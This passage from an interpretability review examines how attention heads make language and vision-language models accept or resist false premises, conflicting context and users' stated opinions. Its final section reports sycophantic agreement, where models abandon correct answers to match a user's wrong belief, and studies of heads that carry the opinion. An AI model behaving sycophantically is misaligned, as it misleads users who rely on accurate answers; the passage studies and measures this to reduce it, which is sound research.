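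Less attention to a false statement doesn't always make a model more likely to correct it. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten newer models statements such as "I believe that X" and asked whether the speaker believes X. The correct answer is yes, even if X is false. The models often answered no because they judged whether X was true instead of whether the speaker believed it. When X was false, this error was associated with more attention to X, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of the ten models.

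To test whether this attention affects the answers, Nguyen and Salim subtracted a constant from the attention scores between the answer and the claim. A constant of 2 would reduce a head's weight on the claim from 30% to about 5%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the subtraction raised the share of correct answers about beliefs in false claims from 59% to 71%. The model still rejected 80% of the false claims when asked whether they were true, down from 83%. The other nine models showed little or no consistent improvement.

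FAITH changes what a few early heads write at the false object, whereas Nguyen and Salim weakened attention to the claim in every layer while the model was answering. Their question is also unusual because disputing the claim is the mistake. Despite these differences, their results are a reason not to treat attention to a false statement as a sign that the model accepts it.

### What counts as a correct answer

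Yuan and colleagues count an answer as correct if the true object appears anywhere in it. This is easy to automate and probably works well for a question about why a film came out in a certain year. But an answer that rejects the premise without giving the right year counts as incorrect, while one that accepts the premise and mentions the true year for some other reason counts as correct.

The rule is least informative for the question about the main characters. A model can list them without mentioning a year, which goes along with the false premise but states nothing false about the date. The rule counts that answer as wrong, just like one that repeats the false year, so the 13B model's 0.8% accuracy doesn't show how often it repeats the error.

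Correcting the year also doesn't make the rest of the answer true. Asked about the main characters of the "1975 film" *Family Plot*, the unmodified model listed Katharine Ross, who isn't in the film. Under FAITH, the model corrected the year to 1976 but gave the same wrong cast. For *All About Eve*, it corrected 1949 to 1950 but still gave Gary Merrill the role that Hugh Marlowe played. Both answers count as free of hallucination. The paper presents its samples as evidence that FAITH doesn't affect the quality of answers.

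### What happens to valid questions

All the questions in the Prize and Movie sets have false premises, so the results can't show how FAITH affects questions with true premises. The modified model might dispute a correct year when asked, for example, why *Dazed and Confused* was released in 1993. Even if the sets included such questions, the scoring rule wouldn't detect this error, because an answer that disputes 1993 will normally contain "1993".

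FAITH also needs the positions of the false tokens, since it acts only there. The researchers knew these positions in their test because they had inserted the errors themselves. Ordinary users don't mark their mistakes, so a practical system would first have to find them or apply FAITH to every date in a question. Most of those dates would be correct, so the lack of a test on valid questions would matter more.

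Wang and colleagues came closest to this test when they ran FAITH on four newer models and four question sets that include valid questions. On most sets, FAITH hardly changed the results. The set closest to the original experiments is Syn-QA2, which also derives its questions from Wikidata. It contains 300 valid questions and 300 with a false premise, including one that asks in which year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. The table shows the share of answers with the lowest score, which an answer gets if it ignores or reinforces a false premise, or if it rejects a valid question as false.

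| Model | False premises ignored, before and after | Valid questions rejected, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33% → 24% | 31% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% → 18% | 36% → 41% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32% → 34% | 21% → 25% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 18% → 19% | 53% → 49% |

Only Llama-3-8B changed much. It ignored false premises 9 percentage points less often but wrongly rejected valid questions 9 points more often, so FAITH seems to have made it more likely to reject questions in general. With 300 questions of each kind, the smaller changes in the other models could easily be due to chance.

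This isn't a clean replication, though. Wang and colleagues write that they disabled the heads reported for the original film questions, citing evidence that these heads transfer between tasks. It is unclear whether they searched for the equivalent heads in each model. If they reused the positions from Llama-2, the test has little bearing on the original claim, because heads with the same number in separately trained models don't correspond to each other. The false premises in Syn-QA2 also involve wrong people and things rather than years that are slightly off. The results show that FAITH isn't a ready-made fix for other models, but not that the original effect was spurious.

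The same trade-off appears in methods that leave the heads alone. Wang and colleagues scored each response from 1 to 5 and combined the average for false-premise questions, $V_F$, with the average for valid ones, $V_T$, according to their estimate that 13% of real questions have a false premise:

$$V = 0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T$$

With this weighting, FAITH lowers Llama-3-8B's result on Syn-QA2 from about 3.5 to 3.1. The next table applies the formula to Google's Gemini 3 Flash on questions about cancer, without reference texts. The percentages are the shares of responses with the top score.

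| Method | False premises fully corrected | Valid questions answered normally | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 29% | 100% | 4.63 |
| Check for false assumptions first | 92% | 5% | 1.66 |
| Prompt optimised on false premises | 97% | 21% | 2.86 |
| Prompt optimised on both kinds | 50% | 96% | 4.65 |

The third method would rank first on a benchmark with only false premises, although with it the model answers only about a fifth of valid questions normally. The last row is more encouraging because the model corrects many more false premises than with a plain question and still answers nearly as many valid questions normally. Wang and colleagues find that plain questions do best overall across their tests, but this case suggests that the trade-off is less severe for some methods than for others.

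They trace most of the problem to fact-checking, because the models tend to reject presuppositions they can't confirm. Better evidence helps in some cases. On Syn-QA2, Gemini 3 Flash with web search correctly judged 93.7% of the false presuppositions and 76.3% of the true ones. Reasoning did not help with the cancer questions. When the model had no reference texts, reasoning lowered its acceptance of true presuppositions from 32.8% to 21.6%.

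Wagner found that models object just as indiscriminately when a prompt tells them to point out false assumptions. With the standard prompt, Llama-3.1-8B explicitly disputed none of the premises in 240 of the Reddit questions. With that instruction, it disputed 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones, in one case claiming that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B disputed 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones.

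The models' hidden states contain useful information that doesn't show up in their answers. Wagner trained a simple classifier on the hidden state at the end of the question, and it separated false from sound premises with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73. A classifier that used only the words in the question reached 0.59. He then gave Llama-3.1-8B the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the hidden-state classifier rated most likely to have false premises. The model disputed 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones, compared with 26% and 20% when he chose the same number of questions at random.

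Wagner says this roughly triples the precision of the objections, but his figures imply a smaller gain. If half the questions have a false premise, the share of objections that target a false premise rises from about 56% to 75%. If only 13% do, it rises from about 16% to 31%, so even with the classifier, more than two thirds of the model's objections would be to questions with sound premises.

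## A false statement in the prompt against a stored fact or a picture

The error in a false-premise question is often a detail such as a year, which makes it hard to trace how the model uses it. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts in which a false sentence is followed by the same sentence with the answer left out, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can continue with the stored answer, "Apple", or the answer given in the prompt, "Google". In more recent experiments, the text contradicts a picture in the model's input instead of a stored fact.

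### Where the stored and stated answers appear

Ortu and colleagues made 10,000 prompts from a collection of facts with plausible false alternatives. They tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, and Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 small gave the stated answer a higher probability than the stored one in 96% of cases, and Pythia did so in about 70%. (One sentence in the paper credits the 96% to the stored answer, but this is a slip.)

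They first applied the logit lens at every position. In GPT-2's early layers, the stored answer had its highest logit at the subject. At the subject's second mention, the first MLP sublayer raised this logit from 0.90 to 1.93. This fits the enrichment Geva and colleagues described. The stated answer had its highest early logit at its own position, because the token there is "Google". In later layers both logits were high at the answer position, and the stated answer's logit became the higher of the two after the fifth layer.

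For each sublayer and each head, the researchers then calculated how far its output at the answer position favours the stated answer:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{logit}(\text{stated}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{stored})$$

A head that adds 1.5 to the logit of "Google" and 0.5 to the logit of "Apple" has a $\Delta$ of 1. Attention sublayers mostly had larger $\Delta$ values than MLP sublayers, and the first five layers had values close to zero. Two heads supplied 75% of layer 7's contribution to the stated answer, and two heads supplied 65% of layer 9's. One head in layer 10 and one in layer 11 supplied about 70% of all the contributions that favoured the stored answer.

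These last two heads attend mainly to "Google" rather than "iPhone", just like the heads that copy "Google", but they lower its logit. They do little to promote "Apple". *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes the same behaviour in these two heads and reports that the one in layer 11 often compensates when researchers remove the one in layer 10.

Ortu and colleagues tested the two heads by multiplying their attention weights from the answer position to "Google" by five, after the softmax so that the other weights stayed the same. The share of prompts in which the stored answer won rose from 4% to 50%. The same change in three Pythia heads raised it from 30% to 50%. Removing the two GPT-2 heads lowered the share from 4.13% to 0.65%. More attention from these heads to a false statement therefore makes the model less likely to repeat it.

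The models also gave the stored answer more often when the two answers were similar, as measured by standard word vectors. For the most similar pairs, Pythia gave the stored answer in almost 45% of cases.

### What changed in the replication

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the original study's main experiments. That study was supposed to use only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement, but GPT-2 small did so for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia for 9,137. After filtering the prompts again, they confirmed most of the results for both models. Attention sublayers contributed more than MLPs, a few attention heads in late layers had most of the influence, and the heads that favoured the stored answer worked by suppressing the false one stated in the prompt.

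The results gave less support to the role of the subject position. In Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B, the stored answer was most visible at the words that express the relation, especially the last such word in the first sentence. At that word, the model is about to predict the developer's name for the first time, so information about "Apple" has probably already moved there from the subject.

The heads in Llama 3.1 8B were also much less specialised, and only one clearly favoured the stated answer. Dotsinski and colleagues tried switching that head off and, separately, boosting attention in the two heads that most favoured the stored answer. Neither change had much effect, with the share of stored answers rising only from 15% to 22%. About half of each answer's final logit appeared in the last layer, which the researchers could not explain. The logit lens may be missing part of what this model does.

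They then varied the prompts for GPT-2 small. In one version they replaced "Redefine" with another opening word. In another they kept "Redefine" but turned the second sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The table shows how often the model gave the stored answer, as a share of the cases in which it gave either answer.

| Prompt | Unmodified model | Attention to the stated answer × 5 |
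|---|---|---|
| Redefine | 5.0% | 46.1% |
| Assess | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Validate | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| Verify | 4.3% | 42.7% |
| Fact Check | 3.4% | 32.1% |
| Review | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| Redefine, followed by a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Asking a question did about as much as changing the attention weights. The two halves of the original prompt are nearly identical, so a model that simply continues repeated text will write "Google". The question removes most of that repetition. (The question prompts are also a partly different set of facts, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable.)

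The 94% is misleading because it leaves out the 1,403 of 4,329 prompts where the answer was neither "Apple" nor "Google". Across all prompts, stored answers rose from 49.8% to 63.5%, while stated answers fell from 50.2% to 4.0%. The change therefore removes the stated answer much more reliably than it restores the stored one, as expected from heads that suppress copying.

The results also depended on subject matter. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and most of these asked which company makes a product whose name begins with the company's own, such as "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". A model can answer these by copying a word from the subject. With the boosted attention weights, the stored answer won most of the time for vehicles, computers and telecommunications, but the stated answer still won in every other category. The 50% figure therefore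 averages prompts where the method works well with prompts where it does much less. Results on a second collection of facts were in the same direction, but only 228 of its prompts were usable.

### Separate heads for memory and context

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about the heads in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. Their prompts state a false capital and then ask for the real one, for example "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" GPT-2 XL gave the stored answer in 59.2% of cases and GPT-J in 37.5%. Both rates are far above the 4% for GPT-2 small, probably in part because these prompts end with a question.

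Attention knockouts in GPT-2 XL showed the familiar order, in which the answer position depends first on the relation in the question and then on the subject. In the middle and late layers, when the model was going to answer "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, while blocking attention to "France" in the false first sentence made it less likely. Because the false sentence also names the subject, it contributed to both answers.

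Jin and colleagues also tried prompts that contained both a true sentence and the false one. GPT-2 XL then gave the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it copied "Paris" from the true sentence and no longer extracted it from the subject. The stored fact presumably still helped the model choose between the two sentences, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model extracted the answer from memory.

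They identified two groups of heads in the middle and late layers. Memory heads promote the stored answer, and context heads promote the one stated in the prompt. They then ranked the heads more precisely using path patching, a form of activation patching that limits how an altered value can reach the output.

Ordinary activation patching combines what a head writes directly to the output with everything that later components do in response. Path patching separates these effects. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced it for attention heads, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths through a network. Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to what is already there. Its final output is

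$$G = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Normally all four $x$'s are the same input, and the subscripts label the four paths it can take to the output. To test the path that runs through both layers, a researcher takes $x_3$ from a different prompt and leaves the other three unchanged. If the output stays the same, that path doesn't matter for this pair of prompts.

Jin and colleagues used nearly the same procedure that Yuan and colleagues used for the false-premise heads in Llama-2. They replaced one head's output with the output it had produced when a placeholder replaced "Rome", and held all other heads at their original outputs, which excludes any effect the head has through later heads. The head's score is the resulting change in the difference between the two answers' probabilities ("Rome" minus "Paris").

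Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues stress that a path-patching result applies only to the prompts used, because the same component can behave differently on other text. They also show how much a plausible explanation can leave out. In one well-known account of how models continue repeated text, one head marks the token that came before, and another uses that mark to find what to copy. In a small two-layer model, the paths in the simplest version of this account explained only 28% of the effect, and adding more paths raised this to 49%.

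After ranking the heads, Jin and colleagues zeroed the output of those that worked against the desired answer. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the average share of stored answers about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share of stated answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing the same heads had less consistent effects on other kinds of facts. In GPT-2 XL, removing context heads raised the share of stored answers from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages, but only from 37.2% to 50.9% in another set, about countries.

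The memory heads seem to conflict with the finding of Ortu and colleagues that the stored answer wins through suppression of the other answer. Part of the disagreement may come from the score, which measures the difference between the two answers, so a head that lowers "Rome" can score the same as one that raises "Paris". But Jin and colleagues also applied the logit lens to memory heads they had chosen by another method, and these heads tended to promote the stored answer itself. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so both mechanisms could exist.

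A more serious problem is that a head's role can change with the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared a single false sentence with a coherent false paragraph in the small model Gemma-2b. They took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the answer stated in the prompt in the single-sentence case. With the paragraph, removing two of these four had the opposite effect. Removing one of those two raised the stated answer's probability by 0.13 with the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph.

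Removing more heads did not always make the stored answer more likely. Its probability with the paragraph was 0.03. Removing the best head raised it to 0.12 and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) similarly criticizes Jin and colleagues for examining each head in isolation and ignoring interactions. The terms "memory head" and "context head" are therefore best read as describing what a head does for one type of prompt.

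### How copying depends on the surrounding words

All of these studies treat copying as something late heads do by attending to the stated answer. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens, but Not Without Attending to Their Context* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines copying in Qwen3-8B more closely. The researchers put one of 100 names in a short prompt, such as one about a friend called Orwell, and asked the model to repeat the name. They blocked attention after the softmax, so the remaining weights didn't grow as they do in ordinary knockouts.

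The model has 36 layers. When the answer position could use the name only within a window of layers in the first half, the model never produced the name. It could produce the name with windows in the second half, especially around layer 20 and near the end, but less so around layer 24. This is consistent with the findings about late heads in GPT-2 and Pythia.

However, the other words in the prompt also had to attend to the name. When He and colleagues blocked this attention, the model often identified the right person but used different words, for example "George" instead of "Orwell". In two of the five prompt templates, it often gave a wrong name or no name at all, because the answer position attended much less to the right name. Restoring the other words' attention in just two layers, such as layers 5 and 6, reversed much of this effect.

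These other words generally didn't contain a usable copy of the name. When the answer position could attend only to them, the model almost always failed. It sometimes recovered the name when a correct and specific description followed it, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", but "a human" did not help. Early layers can therefore affect whether copying succeeds, even though later layers do the copying. This may explain why some searches for influential heads find them early in the network.

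### Following a redefinition or accepting a falsehood

Whether "Google" is a mistake depends on what the user wants. Someone who writes "Redefine" may be setting up a hypothetical, in which case a model that answers "Google" is following instructions. The prompt may also be more up to date than the model's training data. Ortu and colleagues call a model confused when it gives the stored answer despite the redefinition, but they also present a higher rate of stored answers as better factual recall.

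Premise acceptance is different because the user wants to know about the real world and is mistaken about it. The model's answer may be word for word the same in both cases, so counting how often a model repeats the prompt doesn't measure how often it accepts falsehoods. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single passage about 94% to 100% of the time when it contradicted their stored knowledge. That would be the desired behaviour in a system that should answer from supplied documents.

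GPT-2 small seems mostly to be continuing a repeated sentence, and it probably does neither of these things. If it treated the opening words as an instruction, "Fact Check" should have produced more stored answers than "Redefine", but it produced fewer.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", and a question about it. To make clear which answer they wanted, they told the model to ignore the context in one version of the prompt and to listen only to the context in the other. A model got credit only if it answered "Paris" in the first case and "London" in the second. After training on this task, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 got both right in 85% to 95% of cases.

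Because only the instruction differs, any difference inside the model must come from it. In each model, Minder and colleagues found a single direction in one layer that determines which source the answer comes from. Changing the hidden state along this direction switched the answer from one source to the other. The same change also worked in models from the same family that had not had the extra training, and on prompts without any instruction. Such models evidently have some mechanism that selects between the prompt and stored knowledge regardless of which fact is involved.

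But an ordinary false-premise question contains no instruction to ignore anything. The model has to notice the conflict by itself and work out which source the user would want it to trust. The direction shows how a model might carry out that choice, but not whether it would notice the conflict.

### When the picture shows the truth

Experiments with pictures avoid much of this ambiguity because the picture contains the answer to the question. A vision-language model converts an image into a series of vectors, often several hundred, which its language model processes along with the words. Attention heads can therefore draw on the image in the same way as on text.

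Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, studied prompts that overstate the number of objects in an image. They tested LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, each with about 7 billion parameters. They first asked each model to count the objects in each image and kept only the images it counted correctly. Then they asked it to describe one to five more objects than the image showed. For a picture with three waterlilies, the prompt might be "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image".

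When a picture showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. They repeated the prompt's false number in about 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was off by one. With more than four objects, they repeated it in up to 80% or 90% of cases, however large the error. For example, one model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

The models had counted all of these pictures correctly, but they were less certain about the larger numbers. Certainty correlated moderately with resistance to the prompt in Janus-Pro (0.46) and Qwen2-VL (0.37), and weakly in LLaVA-OneVision (0.10).

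Rudman and colleagues argue that these answers are hallucinations even though the prompt asks for a description of four flowers, because the prompt refers to the image and the models describe flowers that aren't in it. In some responses, though, the model only repeats the number and may just be following an awkward instruction.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with its average over all positions in the prompt. This removes the token-specific part of the head's output but keeps the average. They ranked heads by how often this made the model switch from the prompt's number to the true one, then removed the top 3 together in Qwen2-VL and the top 10 together in the other two models. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

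| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt's number, unmodified | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| Prompt's number, random heads removed | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| Prompt's number, selected heads removed | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| True number, unmodified | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| True number, random heads removed | 48.5% | 39.0% | 34.0% |
| True number, selected heads removed | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

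The paper describes this as a reduction of at least 40%, meaning percentage points. The relative reduction in errors was 84% to 97%. The share of responses with the correct number rose less, by 32 to 40 points, because the share with neither number grew from 5–12% to 19–26%.

The control is better than the one Yuan and colleagues used for false-premise heads, because the random heads come from the same layers. The paper doesn't mention separate images for choosing and testing the heads, but a second task, in which prompts gave the wrong colour for an object, provides a partial check. Removing the same heads reduced errors on this task from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

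The most influential head in each model was in the first layer. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision both use the language model Qwen2, and five of their top ten heads were the same. The tendency to repeat the prompt therefore probably comes largely from the language model and not from the parts that process images.

The role of these heads is less clear. In LLaVA-OneVision, the top head attends mostly to nearby text, while in Janus-Pro it attends almost entirely to the image. After the intervention, the models almost stopped writing numbers as digits, the format used in the prompts, even when their answers were correct. This suggests that the heads help copy the prompt's wording. But the models could still repeat a given sentence on request in 96% to 100% of cases. The early heads may instead help represent the number in the prompt, as the false-premise heads may help represent years, and later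 layers may do the copying.

The models' ordinary abilities seemed mostly intact. Accuracy on plain counting questions rose by 4 points in LLaVA-OneVision and changed by about 1 point in the others, and scores on two general benchmarks changed by less than 2 points. The case where the prompt gives the right number matters more for practical use, but for that case the paper reports only how likely the models were to state the number. In Qwen2-VL, the probability of the right number as a word fell by 32.6%, while its probability as a digit rose by only 13.6%. The heads may therefore also help the model repeat correct numbers.

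### Heads that drive the error and heads that resist it

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, looked for influences in both directions. They tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions that presuppose something the picture contradicts, such as a dog on the sofa when the picture shows a cat. Each question came with a neutral version about the same picture.

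They measured how strongly the model favours the false answer $y_h$ over the true answer $y_f$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log p(y_h) - \log p(y_f)$$

They then ran the model on the misleading question, but gave one head the output it had produced for the neutral question. The head's score is the amount by which $\mathcal{L}$ falls. If the probabilities of "dog" and "cat" change from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.4 each, $\mathcal{L}$ falls from 1.1 to 0 and the score is 1.1. A positive score means that the head normally drives the error, and a negative score means that it resists it. (The paper calls this path patching, but its formula doesn't hold the other heads fixed. As written, the score would include effects that pass through later heads.)

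Using 256 examples, Jiang and colleagues found both kinds of heads in all five models, mainly in the middle and deep layers. The driving heads had about 1.5 times the total influence of the resisting heads, but their influence was spread over more heads. The top five heads of each kind accounted for 14% of the driving influence and 27% of the resisting influence.

They checked these roles on 500 new examples by setting the output of whole groups of heads to zero while the model generated its answers. In all five models, removing driving heads reduced errors and removing resisting heads increased them. On average, removing random heads made little difference across five random sets. The random heads came from all layers, so they are a weaker control than random heads from the same layers as the driving and resisting heads would be.

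When the researchers removed 30 heads of each kind together, the error rate was between the rates from removing each kind alone. It was often close to or above the unmodified model's rate. They take this as evidence that a few resisting heads have a large effect on the model's output. Removing equal numbers may exaggerate that effect, because 30 heads account for a larger share of the resisting influence than of the driving influence.

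Removing driving heads could also harm answers to ordinary questions, so Jiang and colleagues developed a version that switches them off only when a simple classifier detects a conflict. The classifier reads the outputs of the resisting heads, which distinguish misleading from neutral questions about objects with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. The last column of the table shows accuracy on the neutral questions before and after applying this conditional method.

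| Model | Errors, unmodified | Errors, driving heads always off | Errors, off only on detected conflict | Neutral questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% | 22.5% | 24.1% | 78.2% → 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% | 25.9% | 26.4% | 74.7% → 74.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% | 22.4% | 26.2% | 71.9% → 70.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% | 42.9% | 46.8% | 73.5% → 68.8% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% | 66.1% | 67.6% | 63.4% → 56.9% |

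The gains are modest in the two Qwen models, which made the fewest errors to begin with. Switching off heads selected on questions about objects also reduced errors about attributes by 7 to 32 points and errors about relations between objects by 3 to 20 points. This supports the view that the heads contribute to a general tendency to follow the premise.

The neutral questions are the kind of test that the original study of false-premise heads lacked, though they don't show how the models handle questions with a true premise. The loss on the neutral questions depends on which model judges the answers. LLaVA-7B lost 6.5 points with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, but only about 1.5 with Llama-3.3-70B. Qwen3-VL lost more with Llama-3.3-70B (2.2 points) than with DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.1).

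## A user's stated opinion and the heads that pass it on

Most of the prompts discussed so far present a false statement as fact. Users also tell models what they believe, and models often agree. A model shows sycophantic agreement when it answers a question correctly if asked plainly but adopts a wrong answer if the user favours it.

This differs from accepting an unmarked false premise. The question "Why did Einstein win the physics Nobel in 1920?" is about the reason, and the model has to detect the wrong year without a cue. In "I think Einstein won in 1920. Which year was it?", the question is about the year, and the user has marked the claim as an opinion that could be wrong. If the model answers 1920, the error is probably not just a missed detail. Researchers don't always make this distinction. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts false factual premises among seven kinds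 of situation in which agreement can conflict with good judgment.

### Three versions of each question

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that carry a user's opinion in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. They used four-option questions on science, medicine and engineering. The plain run contained only the question and its options. The deceptive run added an opinion that named a wrong option, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". In both runs, the researchers started the model's reply with "I believe the answer is (", so the next token was the letter it chose.

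A third version contains no opinion but swaps the labels of the correct option and a wrong one. If helium moves from (D) to (B), the model should now answer B. The letter changes as it does in the deceptive run, but here it changes because the correct option has moved. Comparing the two runs therefore helps separate how the model handles an opinion from how it ordinarily selects an answer.

The researchers first selected questions that the model answered correctly in the plain run and after every swap. From these, they kept only the questions for which at least one wrong opinion changed the model's answer, which was 32.8% of them for Llama. For each remaining question, they used the wrong option that misled the model most.

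To find out when the opinion takes effect, they copied the hidden state at the last position from the plain run into the other two runs, one layer at a time. If $D$ is the logit of the original answer minus that of the new one, the share of the change that a patch reverses is

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{plain}} - D_{\text{changed}}}$$

For example, if $D$ is 4 in the plain run, −2 in the deceptive run and 1 after patching, the patch reverses half of the change.

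In the relabelled run, patching Llama had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. The logit lens also shows the chosen letter emerging just after layer 16. But in the deceptive run, patching began to have an effect around layer 12. The opinion must therefore reach the last position several layers before the chosen letter emerges.

### Finding and removing the opinion heads

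The researchers then patched the output of one head at a time at the last position. From layer 17 on, the heads that mattered in the deceptive run also mattered in the relabelled run (a correlation of 0.85), so they seem to select answers in general. In earlier layers, a few heads, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, had a strong effect only in the deceptive run. Simple classifiers could recover the user's answer from these heads' outputs in the deceptive run, but detected little trace of the correct answer in either run.

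In the main result, replacing the outputs of the four strongest opinion heads in Llama with outputs from the plain run reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The plain run ends in the correct answer, so the replacement outputs might have carried that answer with them. The classifiers suggest that the replacement mostly just removed the opinion.

The starting value is 100% because of how the questions were selected. Across all the questions Llama knew, the value would fall from about 33% to about 4%, as long as patching causes no new errors.

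In a separate test, the researchers set the output of single heads to zero. The table shows both tests for all three models.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads patched together | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Sycophantic answers remaining | 13.5% | 18.6% | 23.0% |
| Largest gain in accuracy under a wrong opinion, one head zeroed | 44 points | 16.0 points | 17.8 points |
| Largest loss in accuracy on plain questions, one head zeroed | 6 points | 4.9 points | 5.3 points |

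The paper gives the last two rows as percentages, but they must be percentage points. On the selected questions, accuracy starts at 0% when the user states a wrong opinion, so a relative gain of 44% would be impossible. Plain accuracy starts at 100%, so a 6% loss and a 6-point loss are the same. The largest gain and the largest loss may come from different heads.

Zeroing a head also removes whatever else it does, which may be why it lowers accuracy somewhat on plain questions. In Mistral and Gemma, no single head passes on as much of the opinion as one does in Llama.

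### What the heads read and what they pass on

The paper's diagram shows the opinion heads attending to the token that names the user's answer, but this is an inference, because the paper reports no attention weights for these heads. The plain and deceptive prompts differ only in the opinion, so any change in a head's output must originate there. But the information could have reached the heads through later tokens, such as those that close the user's message. Blocking attention from the last position to the user's answer token, in these heads only, would test whether the heads get the information directly from that token.

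The model might also simply be copying the user, since its reply begins with the user's own words. GPT-2 small repeated false statements in much the same situation. To test this, Chen and colleagues had the user describe the wrong answer without naming it, for example calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". Eight of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads were the same as before, and all three models gave in more often than when the user gave a letter. Eight of ten were also the same for free-form trivia questions, and for conversations in which the user rejected the model's first answer and proposed another. None of the ten heads behaved like the heads that continue repeated text.

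The opinion heads seem to pass on mostly a pointer to the user's answer. The researchers took a head's output from one trivia question and inserted it into an unrelated one. Doing this with the later answer-selecting heads made the first question's wrong answer considerably more likely. The effect was only about a fifth as large with opinion heads. A signal that means something like "the option the user named" has little to refer to outside its original prompt.

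*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the later step in more detail. The study placed misleading passages before the options and traced the resulting errors in four model families. In Llama 3, the most influential head was in layer 17, where Chen and colleagues find that answer selection begins. This head copies whichever option it attends to. Heads in shallower layers, which attend mainly to keywords in the passage, write a feature into the hidden states at the options. The persuasive passage changes this feature, which redirects the layer 17 head's attention to the wrong option.

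Chat training builds on opinion heads already present in the base model and strengthens an existing tendency to take up stated answers. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B isn't trained on conversations with a user, so Chen and colleagues replaced the opinion with a bare assertion, "The answer is (B)", and tested both versions with that wording. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both, but the heads had more than twice the effect in the chat version (0.116 against 0.051). The answer-selecting heads had hardly changed.

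### When the user only expresses doubt

A user can also object without proposing another answer, as in "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In Llama, only four of the ten strongest heads in this case were also among the ten strongest for a stated opinion. Several of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. This is plausible because patching the heads helps restore the correct answer, but the study did not directly measure whether they lower its logit. Gemma changed its answer after this kind of objection on only 0.8% of the questions it could answer correctly, too few to analyse.

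Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the same kind of objection in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, using TruthfulQA. For each head, they trained a classifier to distinguish conversations in which the model abandoned a correct answer from those in which it kept the answer. The classifiers were accurate for only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers. The researchers then steered the outputs of the heads with the most accurate classifiers away from the direction associated with giving in.

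| Correct answers abandoned | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Prompt telling the model to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Heads steered in a random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Heads steered with the classifiers | 34.4% | 25.0% |

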